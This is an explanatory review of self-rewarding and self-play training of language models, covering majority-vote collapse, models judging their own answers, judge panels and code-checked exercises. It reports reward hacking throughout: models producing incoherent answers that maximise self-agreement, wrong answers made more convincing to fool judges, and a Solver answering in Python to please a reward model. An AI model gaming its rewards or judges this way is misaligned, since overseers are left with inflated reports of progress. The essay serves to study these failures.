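People recognised the exploits in the boat race and in hide-and-seek by watching the agents. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they could have learned little from the reward alone. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock every box. Ratings that compare an agent with its earlier versions can show that it is improving, but not whether it has learned something new or refined an old skill. The team also tracked how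 far boxes and ramps moved, but such statistics are ambiguous and become harder to design as environments grow. The researchers expect that judging agents by observation will become intractable too.

OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. A closed loop excludes such feedback, but its designer can build in monitoring beforehand, as Roth and colleagues did with code that flags every use of a planted exploit. Such code reliably catches the flaws its author has thought of, but it may miss others. Baker and colleagues, for example, did not know their simulator allowed surfing until the seekers did it, 380 million games into training.

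## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself?

In a game, the rules or the simulator determine who has won. A language model that practises on mathematics problems without an answer key has nothing comparable, so many researchers reward it for agreeing with itself. The model writes N solutions to the same problem, and a program compares their final answers. The self-consistency reward for a solution y is

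r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common final answer, and 0 otherwise.

Some proposer–solver loops, such as R-Zero, also use this reward for the solver.

A model that solves a problem only 40% of the time will usually still give the correct answer more often than any other if its wrong answers are scattered across many possibilities. Its most common answer is then better than a typical single answer, so the model can learn from being rewarded for matching it.

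Confidence rewards use the probabilities the model assigns as it writes, so they don't need a vote. A solution consists of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the possible tokens at position t, and pₜ is the probability it gave the token it wrote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares four confidence rewards with majority voting.

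| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U‖Pₜ), where U gives every token the same probability | Predictions far from an even spread |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(Pₜ), where H(P) = −Σ P(v) log P(v) | Few plausible choices at each position |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/T) Σ log pₜ | Likely tokens, on average |
| Probability | p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T | A likely solution as a whole |

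All of these are intrinsic rewards.

### Why the first majority wins

A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the e^(R/β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives solutions that reach the majority answer a factor of e^(1/β) and all others a factor of 1. If the majority answer has probability p before the update and p′ after it, then

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If the next update starts from the new policy and the majority is the same, the odds grow by the same factor again. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer, p, then converges to 1, so the model ends up always giving its first majority answer.

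They make two assumptions. The majority answer must stay the same throughout training, and every update must raise its probability. (Strictly, the proof needs each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best policy, since ever smaller steps might never get there.)

Suppose β = 1, so each full update multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Suppose also that the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time.

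| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The model was almost as likely to give the right answer as its most common wrong one, but three updates nearly eliminated the right answer. If the 40% answer had been correct, the same updates would have raised the model's accuracy from 40% to 93%. He and colleagues call this process sharpening because it strengthens whatever preference the model already has.

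If β were as large as 1, a KL penalty that always measured distance from the original model would in theory stop this at the first row of updates, with the wrong answer at a probability of 0.64. With β = 0.005, a value He and colleagues tried, a single full update multiplies the odds by e²⁰⁰, roughly 10⁸⁷. This is consistent with the finding that adding the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

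Real updates move a model only part of the way to the theorem's result. To check the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems, sampling 1,024 solutions at each step. The most common answer to each problem started with between 7% and 15% of the votes, stayed the most common throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

The assumption of a stable majority is less reliable with fewer votes. In the example above, the right answer would win a vote among eight solutions about 36% of the time if the other answers were too scattered to win. If it happened to win a few of these votes early in training, it could become the model's most common answer. Most of He and colleagues' training runs used eight solutions.

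### Why it works at first

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. The model's accuracy peaked at about double its level before training. With two of the collections, its peak matched that of a model trained on the true answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it reached 75% of the other model's final performance. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, majority voting matched or beat true answers on three tests early in training.

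Sharpening accounts for some of this, because a model that often knows the answer but gives it inconsistently can improve by giving it more consistently. But the majority vote itself also becomes more accurate, which could not happen if each problem only sharpened towards its own first majority. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) looked at 134 hard problems that their model had not trained on. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would have changed.

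Their explanation is that problems share the model's weights. In their runs, each update combined the signals from a batch of 256 problems, and a problem's own signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A correct majority answer gives the same signal as the true answer would. Errors from wrong majority answers push the weights in a direction specific to each problem, so they mostly cancel out over a large batch.

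Wilson and colleagues measured this using the cosine between the expected update under a given reward and the expected update under true answers, which is 1 if they point the same way. For majority voting, it was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they tested. Their other comparisons, all on one model, show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number:

| Reward | Cosine with true-answer update |
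|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| True rewards, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| True rewards, 20% flipped according to the solution's length | 0.29 |
| True rewards, about 31% flipped according to length | −0.13 |
| A confidence reward | 0.90 |

Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The confidence reward falls short because it favours the same kind of solution on every problem, so its errors add up.

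This is good evidence about single updates, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of training are equivalent. After 20 steps, majority-vote training had raised the accuracy of the majority vote on 500 test problems from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers had raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues also followed the errors over nine steps, a very short stretch of a training run, and found that they accumulated slightly faster than they would if each step's errors were unrelated to those of the step before.

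### The collapse

When He and colleagues kept training, the majority-vote reward continued to rise while accuracy fell on both the training problems and the tests. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch settings, KL penalties and numbers of solutions per problem. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but it lasted through a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. A vote over more solutions more reliably identifies the answer the model currently gives most often, but it also reinforces that answer more strongly. Bigger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family.

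He et al. then combined the most stable settings, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes over the data. They conclude that collapse is inevitable. This goes slightly beyond their results, because training with self-certainty as the reward stayed stable under several settings for as long as they ran it, though it improved the model very little.

The five rewards failed in three ways:

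- With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined gradually.
- With the probability reward, solutions became too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to 0.35, while a hundred such tokens multiply to 0.00003, so a model earns more by leaving out its working.
- With the two entropy rewards, the model repeated itself. These rewards are averages, and a model can raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict, such as a phrase it has just written.

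Shafayat and colleagues saw the most extreme outcome. On DAPO, their model's test accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as its reward and its distance from the original model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, it answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1. These responses earn the maximum reward because their final answers always agree.

The sharpening theorem doesn't predict this. It says that each problem should settle on its own first majority answer, which would leave many answers correct. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation of why a model would drift towards one answer for everything. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the preference on problem i is

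zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is a tendency shared by all problems, such as a liking for the number 1, and λ is the strength of its influence. With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives a contribution from every problem. If v happens to lean slightly one way, undecided problems produce more votes that way, and those votes strengthen the lean. Problems stop amplifying it once they are confident enough (above about 79%, with three votes per problem). But with more problems in the training set, each takes longer to get there, so the shared tendency has longer to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

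N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial chance lean and G is larger the less confident the model is at the start. In one set of simulations, the model began with 62% confidence on each problem and λ was 0.1. The threshold was about 536 problems. In runs that collapsed, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version built so that shared tendencies cancelled out never collapsed, but adding a shared tendency back made it collapse. This fits Wilson and colleagues' finding that only shared errors survive in a large batch. However, Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Predictions based on the small network's initial state were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse, so we can't yet use the formula to determine how many problems are safe.

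### Small sets of problems

Training seems to be more stable on small sets of problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Three repetitions each at 32, 128 and 512 problems gave the same pattern.

This makes majority voting more attractive for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. When He et al. did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. Shafayat et al. saw the same pattern with 30 problems and suggest that training stops by itself. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, and because updates depend on how each reward compares with the average, the model has nothing left to learn from that problem. A large dataset, by contrast, keeps supplying problems on which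 the model's solutions still disagree.

A model that avoids collapse may still not find the right answers. Shafayat et al. found that test-time training gave only a limited gain over taking a majority vote from the untrained model. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The correctness of the model's preferred answer changed in only three cases, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

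He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every training label was wrong, yet the model had improved on two tests made up of other problems, so correct labels can't explain the improvement. He and colleagues cite *No Free Lunch* (2025), which attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the expected answer format. If that happened here, some of the early improvement in other experiments may also have little to do with whether the majority answer is correct.

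Training on a small set of problems can still fail. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct training on the 2025 AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year. Almost none of the model's majority answers were correct. Its solutions came to agree almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero. The sharpening theorem predicts this result for problems that are too hard for the model, and a user who saw only the rising agreement would have mistaken it for success.

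### Using collapse as a test

He and colleagues use the timing of collapse to judge how suitable a model is for ordinary training with true answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions whose majority-vote reward matches the reward they would get if checked against the true answer. By that step, nearly all the solutions agree on wrong answers. A model whose confident answers are mostly right should take longer to collapse, and should also be a better candidate for ordinary training.

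The test covered seven models from three families, using settings that speed up collapse. The models lasted between 14 and 195 steps before collapsing, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training. The test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on true answers. It also predicted the gains better than a common alternative, which measures how much more often a model solves a problem when it has many attempts.

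He and colleagues say that the test needs no true answers. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the true one. Someone without an answer key would need a substitute sign of collapse, such as near-total agreement, but the results on small datasets show that this can also occur in a healthy run. The Model Collapse Step is better seen as a way to choose a model that takes little computation when some answers are available. The sample of seven models is also small.

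### Can anything prevent it?

The simplest of the three remedies Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early. Accuracy on different tests peaked at about the same time, so checking the model against true answers for 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. This works well, but it requires correct answers from outside the model.

They also took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed, so that the labels could not change as the model trained. Training became much more stable, with comparable accuracy. But training can still fail with fixed labels. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled solutions once for 1,024 problems and made 1,024 updates from the same fixed rewards. Agreement became complete and test accuracy dropped to zero. Wilson and colleagues also found that labels from the original model gave far less of the useful update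 than labels from the current one, even though they were nearly as accurate.

The most promising remedy for a closed loop was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be identified without an answer key by how often the model's answers agree. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in three passes over this subset, and accuracy came close to what training with true answers on all of DAPO achieved. But the reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so the model may have had little left to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that collapse could still happen with more training.

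Several newer methods try to make the labels more reliable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EasyRL, which starts with 2,000 easy problems that have true answers and adds 18,000 harder ones that don't. In each round, the model labels the harder problems where two of its solutions agree, reconsiders those where it is moderately uncertain, and leaves the rest for later. It then trains on these labels and the true answers.

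Requiring two solutions to agree does little to filter out a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. In the example where the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, two solutions would agree on the wrong answer 16% of the time and on the right one 12% of the time. The true answers are probably a large part of what keeps EasyRL on course, and because every round includes them, the method isn't a closed loop.

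Yu and colleagues report that the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests rose from 38.5 to 45.3, 46.6 and 50.6 over three rounds. Nearly all of the last gain comes from two small tests, on which the model solved six more problems out of 70, so it is weak evidence that improvement is speeding up. Three rounds are also too few to show whether EasyRL prevents collapse, because plain majority voting can look healthy for hundreds of steps before collapsing.

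*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model to imitate what it would write if it had already seen its own majority answer. After training, the model solved problems that it had failed 32 times out of 32 before, which counts against the idea that such methods only make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time, so it may already have been able to solve at least some of these problems. Training also lasted for only one pass over the data, so the result doesn't show what longer training would do. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, covers methods that discard uncertain votes or step in when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It concludes that these methods reduce the model's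 bias towards its own answers, but that the reward still depends on those answers.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested what would happen if a method could recognise wrong majority votes perfectly. The researchers used true answers to find solutions that had been rewarded for matching a wrong majority, and gave them almost no weight in training. This greatly reduced collapse, and most models did about as well as when trained on true answers throughout. But without a KL penalty, one model (Phi4-mini-instruct) tended to collapse both with this correction and with ordinary training on true answers. Some collapses therefore have causes other than self-agreement, so a fair test of a new method needs an equally long comparison run trained on true answers.

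## Can a model reliably judge its own answers?

Majority voting works only when a program can compare final answers, so it can't grade an essay or a piece of advice, but a language model can score any text. A model that scores an answer without seeing the correct one is called a reference-free judge. In a self-rewarding loop, the model is the reference-free judge of its own work.

### Where self-judging comes from

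Developers first used AI judges to reduce their need for human labels. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes using a model instead of people to judge which of two responses was less harmful. People wrote 16 principles, and the model applied one at random to each of 182,831 pairs. People still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness. A preference model trained on both sets provided the reward for training the assistants. After too much training, the assistants could become overly harsh, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful requests.

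In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same model as both the judge and the model being trained. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading, selected so that the grades agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of 5. The highest- and lowest-graded answers formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other.

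After two rounds of this, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. The model also became a slightly better judge, although it had received no new grading examples. When it compared two answers, its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human-filtered examples used before self-training had raised agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

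Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. The answers more than doubled in length, which may have helped them win, and the model improved little in mathematics and logical reasoning. They left open whether the model could hack its own reward. They also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive versions and decide when to stop training, so the process did not rely only on the model's own judgments.

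### Is judging easier than answering?

Self-judging can help only if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. This is often true for people, who can check a completed sudoku much faster than they can solve one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, test it in language models by discarding the answers a model rejects and measuring how much better the remaining ones are. Write a for the model's accuracy, f for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and n for the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The accuracy of the accepted answers is then

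a(1 − n) / [a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f].

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them could raise accuracy by up to 22 points. If the model accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rate, filtering would not help.

The smallest models gained nothing from filtering under nearly every method of judging, even though they could solve some of the problems. Larger models did gain, and with some methods their gain, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. But when Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training, the gain shrank to about zero within a few rounds in both large and small models, and the answers became less varied.

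### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou studied what happens when the judge's verdicts are the training reward. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. Zhou told the model to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 21%.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then acted as a judge and scored them from 0 to 1. Answers scoring at least 0.5 were accepted, and DPO trained the model to prefer them to rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 separate questions with the true answers, which neither the judge nor the training had used. The share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct had gone from 0.209 to 0.202.

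Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, training could have made the judge more lenient. To test this, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade the new answers to a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter on average than before, so obvious padding does not explain the increase. They were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors.

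An oracle control showed that the judge-based reward caused the change in the gap between pass rate and accuracy. When the reward used true answers instead of the judge's verdicts, with the same questions and training method, the gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about three points.

Using the judge to choose answers does similar damage, even without any training. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou picked one per problem that the model itself approved. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.59 for these programs, compared with 0.20 for programs picked at random. The share that passed their tests was barely higher, at 29% compared with 27%.

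### How large the gap can get

The judge accepts a share 1 − n of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

p = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f.

Subtracting the accuracy a gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

p − a = (1 − a)f − an.

The gap grows when the judge passes wrong answers and shrinks when it rejects correct ones. It is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts every answer (f = 1 and n = 0).

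Zhou's figures fit the formula. Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and n was 0.036, so the formula gives a gap of 0.507, exactly the measured difference between pass rate and accuracy. After training, f was 0.906 and n was 0.035, so it gives about 0.72. The reported gap is 0.735, but it is averaged over three runs, while these error rates come from the run with the mildest hacking.

The same figures show that the judge's verdicts became less useful after training. Filtering answers by those verdicts would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28% before training, but only from 20% to 21% afterwards.

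No experiment could break the ceiling of 1 − a, which Zhou calls a falsifiable bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The empirical finding is that accuracy hardly changed in these runs, so the accuracy before training indicated how large the gap could become. The gap came close to the ceiling when accuracy was low.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after self-play |
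|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

Zhou partly created the problem by stopping the model from reasoning, since the gap was far smaller when the model could reason. But a self-play loop is meant to push a model towards problems it can't yet solve, where accuracy is low even with reasoning.

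High accuracy early in a long run doesn't prevent later failure either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with reasoning allowed. After each solution, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the log of the probability it gave "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking that of a model trained on the true answers. Much of this gain probably came from learning to present answers properly, because *J-Zero* reports a score of 87% for the same model on the same benchmark before any training.

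When Rentschler and Roberts continued training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or followed by assurances that it had to be correct. Zhou's ceiling does not help in such a run, because the ceiling rises as accuracy falls. Zhou's longest runs lasted five rounds, which may have been too short for accuracy to collapse.

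### Why a panel shares the weakness

A natural remedy is to bring in other judges. Zhou had several grade the same model's answers, without retraining them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

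The 55% comes from a single run, and the average over three runs was 65%. Of the judges, only Qwen3-4B had taken part in the training, so the other judges' rising acceptance means the model had not merely learned to exploit a quirk in its own judging.

If the three judges made their mistakes independently, the panel's error rate would be the product of their individual rates. That would be about 24% before training and 47% afterwards, but the actual rates were 44% and 55%. Shared mistakes therefore nearly doubled the panel's error rate before training. After training, the main problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even a panel of independent judges would have performed poorly.

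Zhou explains the pattern by supposing that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of polished wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of all wrong answers are polished. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. Both judges accept 81% of the polished answers and 1% of the clumsy ones, or 41% of all wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 25%. If training makes every wrong answer polished, both judges accept 81% of them. Zhou proves that, under this assumption, a majority vote, an average or any other rule in which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer has the same weakness.

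Training on the panel's verdicts raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also saw accuracy collapse when they averaged the verdicts of four models.

Other research suggests why different models might share these blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor warning sign of shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models share a mistake and each makes it consistently,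 there is no contradiction to detect.

A judge from another model family can still be an improvement. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that stronger models are worse at checking their own answers but better at checking those of other families. Zhou's results partly fit this. Training Qwen3-4B on a Llama judge's verdicts left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 when it judged itself on the same sample. But that gap is still very large, and Gemma was no harder to fool than the model itself.

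### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if it was uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. That false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted a proposed answer as accepted only if the two matched. The judge could see the proposed answer throughout.

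A judge that solves each problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the rate at which it gets those problems wrong, which was about 7% here. Comparing the two rates can reveal a judge that isn't solving the problems itself. If it accepts 71.9% of wrong answers but gets only 7% of the problems wrong, the proposed answer must be influencing it.

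Completely hiding the proposed answer worked just as well. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds in three runs.

The model had 20% accuracy when it had to write answers without reasoning, and 93% accuracy as a judge, when it could work through the problem. In the replication with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and could reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having more room to reason.

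The remedy has other limits:

- The judge must be able to solve the task. On the coding problems, committing to an answer first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.588 to 0.637 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own programs were mostly wrong.
- The answers must be matchable. Two good essays on the same subject won't match, and Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research.
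- The judge's mistakes must be largely independent of the model's. If both tend to make the same error, a match is weak evidence, as it is in majority voting.
- The reward did not make the model better at mathematics. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the remedy stopped false reports of progress without producing any progress.

Hacking also depends partly on chance. Of five runs with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, three showed clear hacking, with pass rates rising by 16 to 21 points and no real change in accuracy. The other two showed none, so a developer who tried the method once could have concluded that it was safe. Zhou repeated three runs with Qwen3-4B solving each problem first, and the gap stayed at about zero in all three. One of those three had shown no hacking with the ordinary judge, so this demonstrates prevention in two runs.

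All of this concerns a judge that reads one answer on its own. Debate, in which a second model tries to show the judge the answer's errors, might work differently.

### A Solver that answered in Python

Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) met a similar problem on open-ended tasks. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, they had one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, act as both Challenger and Solver. The Solver wrote several answers to each query q, and a separate reward model scored them. The Challenger received a reward of −V(q), where V(q) is the average score, so it did best with queries that the Solver answered badly.

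In some early experiments, the Solver began answering most queries in Python, even when code was clearly unhelpful, because the reward model gave these answers high scores. The Challenger was rewarded for queries that led to low scores, which meaningless queries also did. A KL penalty discouraged meaningless queries, but the game could still degenerate into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

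Kuba and colleagues added a second score to both players' rewards. A frozen copy of the original model rated each exchange from 0 to 7, giving one point for each criterion the exchange met. Two of the points depended on whether the query was clear, so the Challenger lost reward by writing nonsense. They report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely. The added score is also a self-judgement, but it was probably harder for the players to exploit because the judge was frozen and its criteria covered several aspects of the exchange.

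The method is "data-free" only in that nobody supplied prompts for the training, because the reward model that favoured Python had learned from human feedback. OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) lists the model's four sources: human comparisons of summaries, human comparisons of answers written with the help of web search, Anthropic's human-feedback conversations and a synthetic set. OpenAssistant reports that the model picked the preferred answer 71%, 62% and 69% of the time on the three human sets, where guessing would get 50%. It scored 99.9% on the synthetic set, probably because a superficial pattern gave the preferred answer away. The error rates on the human sets leave a Solver many mistakes to exploit.

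For their reported results, Kuba and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training that series on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million. Human annotators verified a small share of the pairs, and language models labelled many others using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The self-play run therefore drew on millions of recorded preferences through its reward model.

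With GPT-4o as the referee, the self-play model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model. Because the referee could declare ties, two equal models would each win about a third. A model trained on real prompts with the same reward model won 40.9%, so self-play replaced the prompts with almost no loss in win rate. When Kuba and colleagues applied self-play to the model trained on real prompts, its win rate rose to 43.1%. Without the added quality score, self-play lowered it slightly, to 40.0%. They acknowledge that the reward model's judgement limits how good the Solver can become.

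### Labels that the judge does not make

*J-Zero* tries to raise that limit by training the Judge during self-play without using the Judge's own scores as labels. The method relies on two kinds of pairs in which one answer should be better because of how the system produced it.

In the first kind of comparison, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task. The label marks the Solver's answer as better because the Solver has trained to answer well, while the Challenger has trained only to set hard tasks. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The label marks the combined answer as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

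An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, checked these labels in each round. It agreed with 87.9% of the Solver-over-Challenger labels at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became too hard for either role to answer well. For the combined answers, agreement began at 21.1% because the Solver was not yet good enough at the parts. Agreement passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

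Training used equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of the labels were right in the first round, rising to around 70% later. The Judge did learn from these labels. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the improvement was on pairs in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is evidence against the idea that a judge in a self-play loop must become easier to impress.

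The effect on the Solver was smaller than the overall gains suggest. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Training | Tasks with checkable results | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Self-play with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Self-play with a Judge that also trains | 54.4 | 20.8 |

A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge achieved most of the improvement, but it levelled off after about three rounds, while the full method kept improving through all ten. The Judge also began as a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, so J-Zero's "zero data" includes the same preference data as Meta's system. J-Zero raised the overall score by only about one point when it used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead of Qwen.

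The open-ended scores call for more caution than the others because language models assigned them without reference answers. Zhou's results give reason to distrust such scores when the model being scored was trained against the same kind of judge. The gains on checkable tasks don't have this weakness.

The labels are also less independent of the Judge than they appear. The Judge's scores shape the Solver, and half of the labels then favour the Solver's answers over the Challenger's. If the Solver had learned to raise its scores through a bad habit, such as padding its answers, those labels would train the Judge to prefer padding. The RM-Bench results suggest that this did not happen much, if at all. But the Solver trained for only 15 steps in each round, or 150 in total, and plain majority voting has appeared stable for longer than that before collapsing.

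## Does a program that checks answers settle the matter?

A judge model can accept a wrong answer because it is neatly presented, but presentation doesn't affect a program's output. Some self-play systems therefore base their rewards on running code. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a language model writes its own programming exercises and the system runs Python code to get the correct answers.

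### How Absolute Zero works

Each exercise has a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The model practises working out one part from the others. In deduction tasks, it predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output. In induction tasks, it sees pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

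A deduction task goes through these steps:

1. The model, as proposer, sees earlier exercises and writes a program and an input that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the exercise if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses certain risky software packages.
3. Python runs the program again, and the system discards the exercise if the output has changed.
4. The output becomes the answer key, and the exercise joins a growing store.
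5. The model, as solver, predicts the output, and Python compares the prediction with the key.
6. An update trains the model on the rewards from both roles.

For abduction, any input that produces the right output counts as correct. For induction, the model sees only half of the input-output pairs and its program must also work on the other half, so memorising the examples isn't enough.

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

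r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

An exercise earns 0.75 if the solver gets it right in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the solver gets it right in six. The formula gives the most reward for an exercise that the solver gets right exactly once, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. An exercise that the solver never gets right earns nothing, which removes the incentive to set impossible ones.

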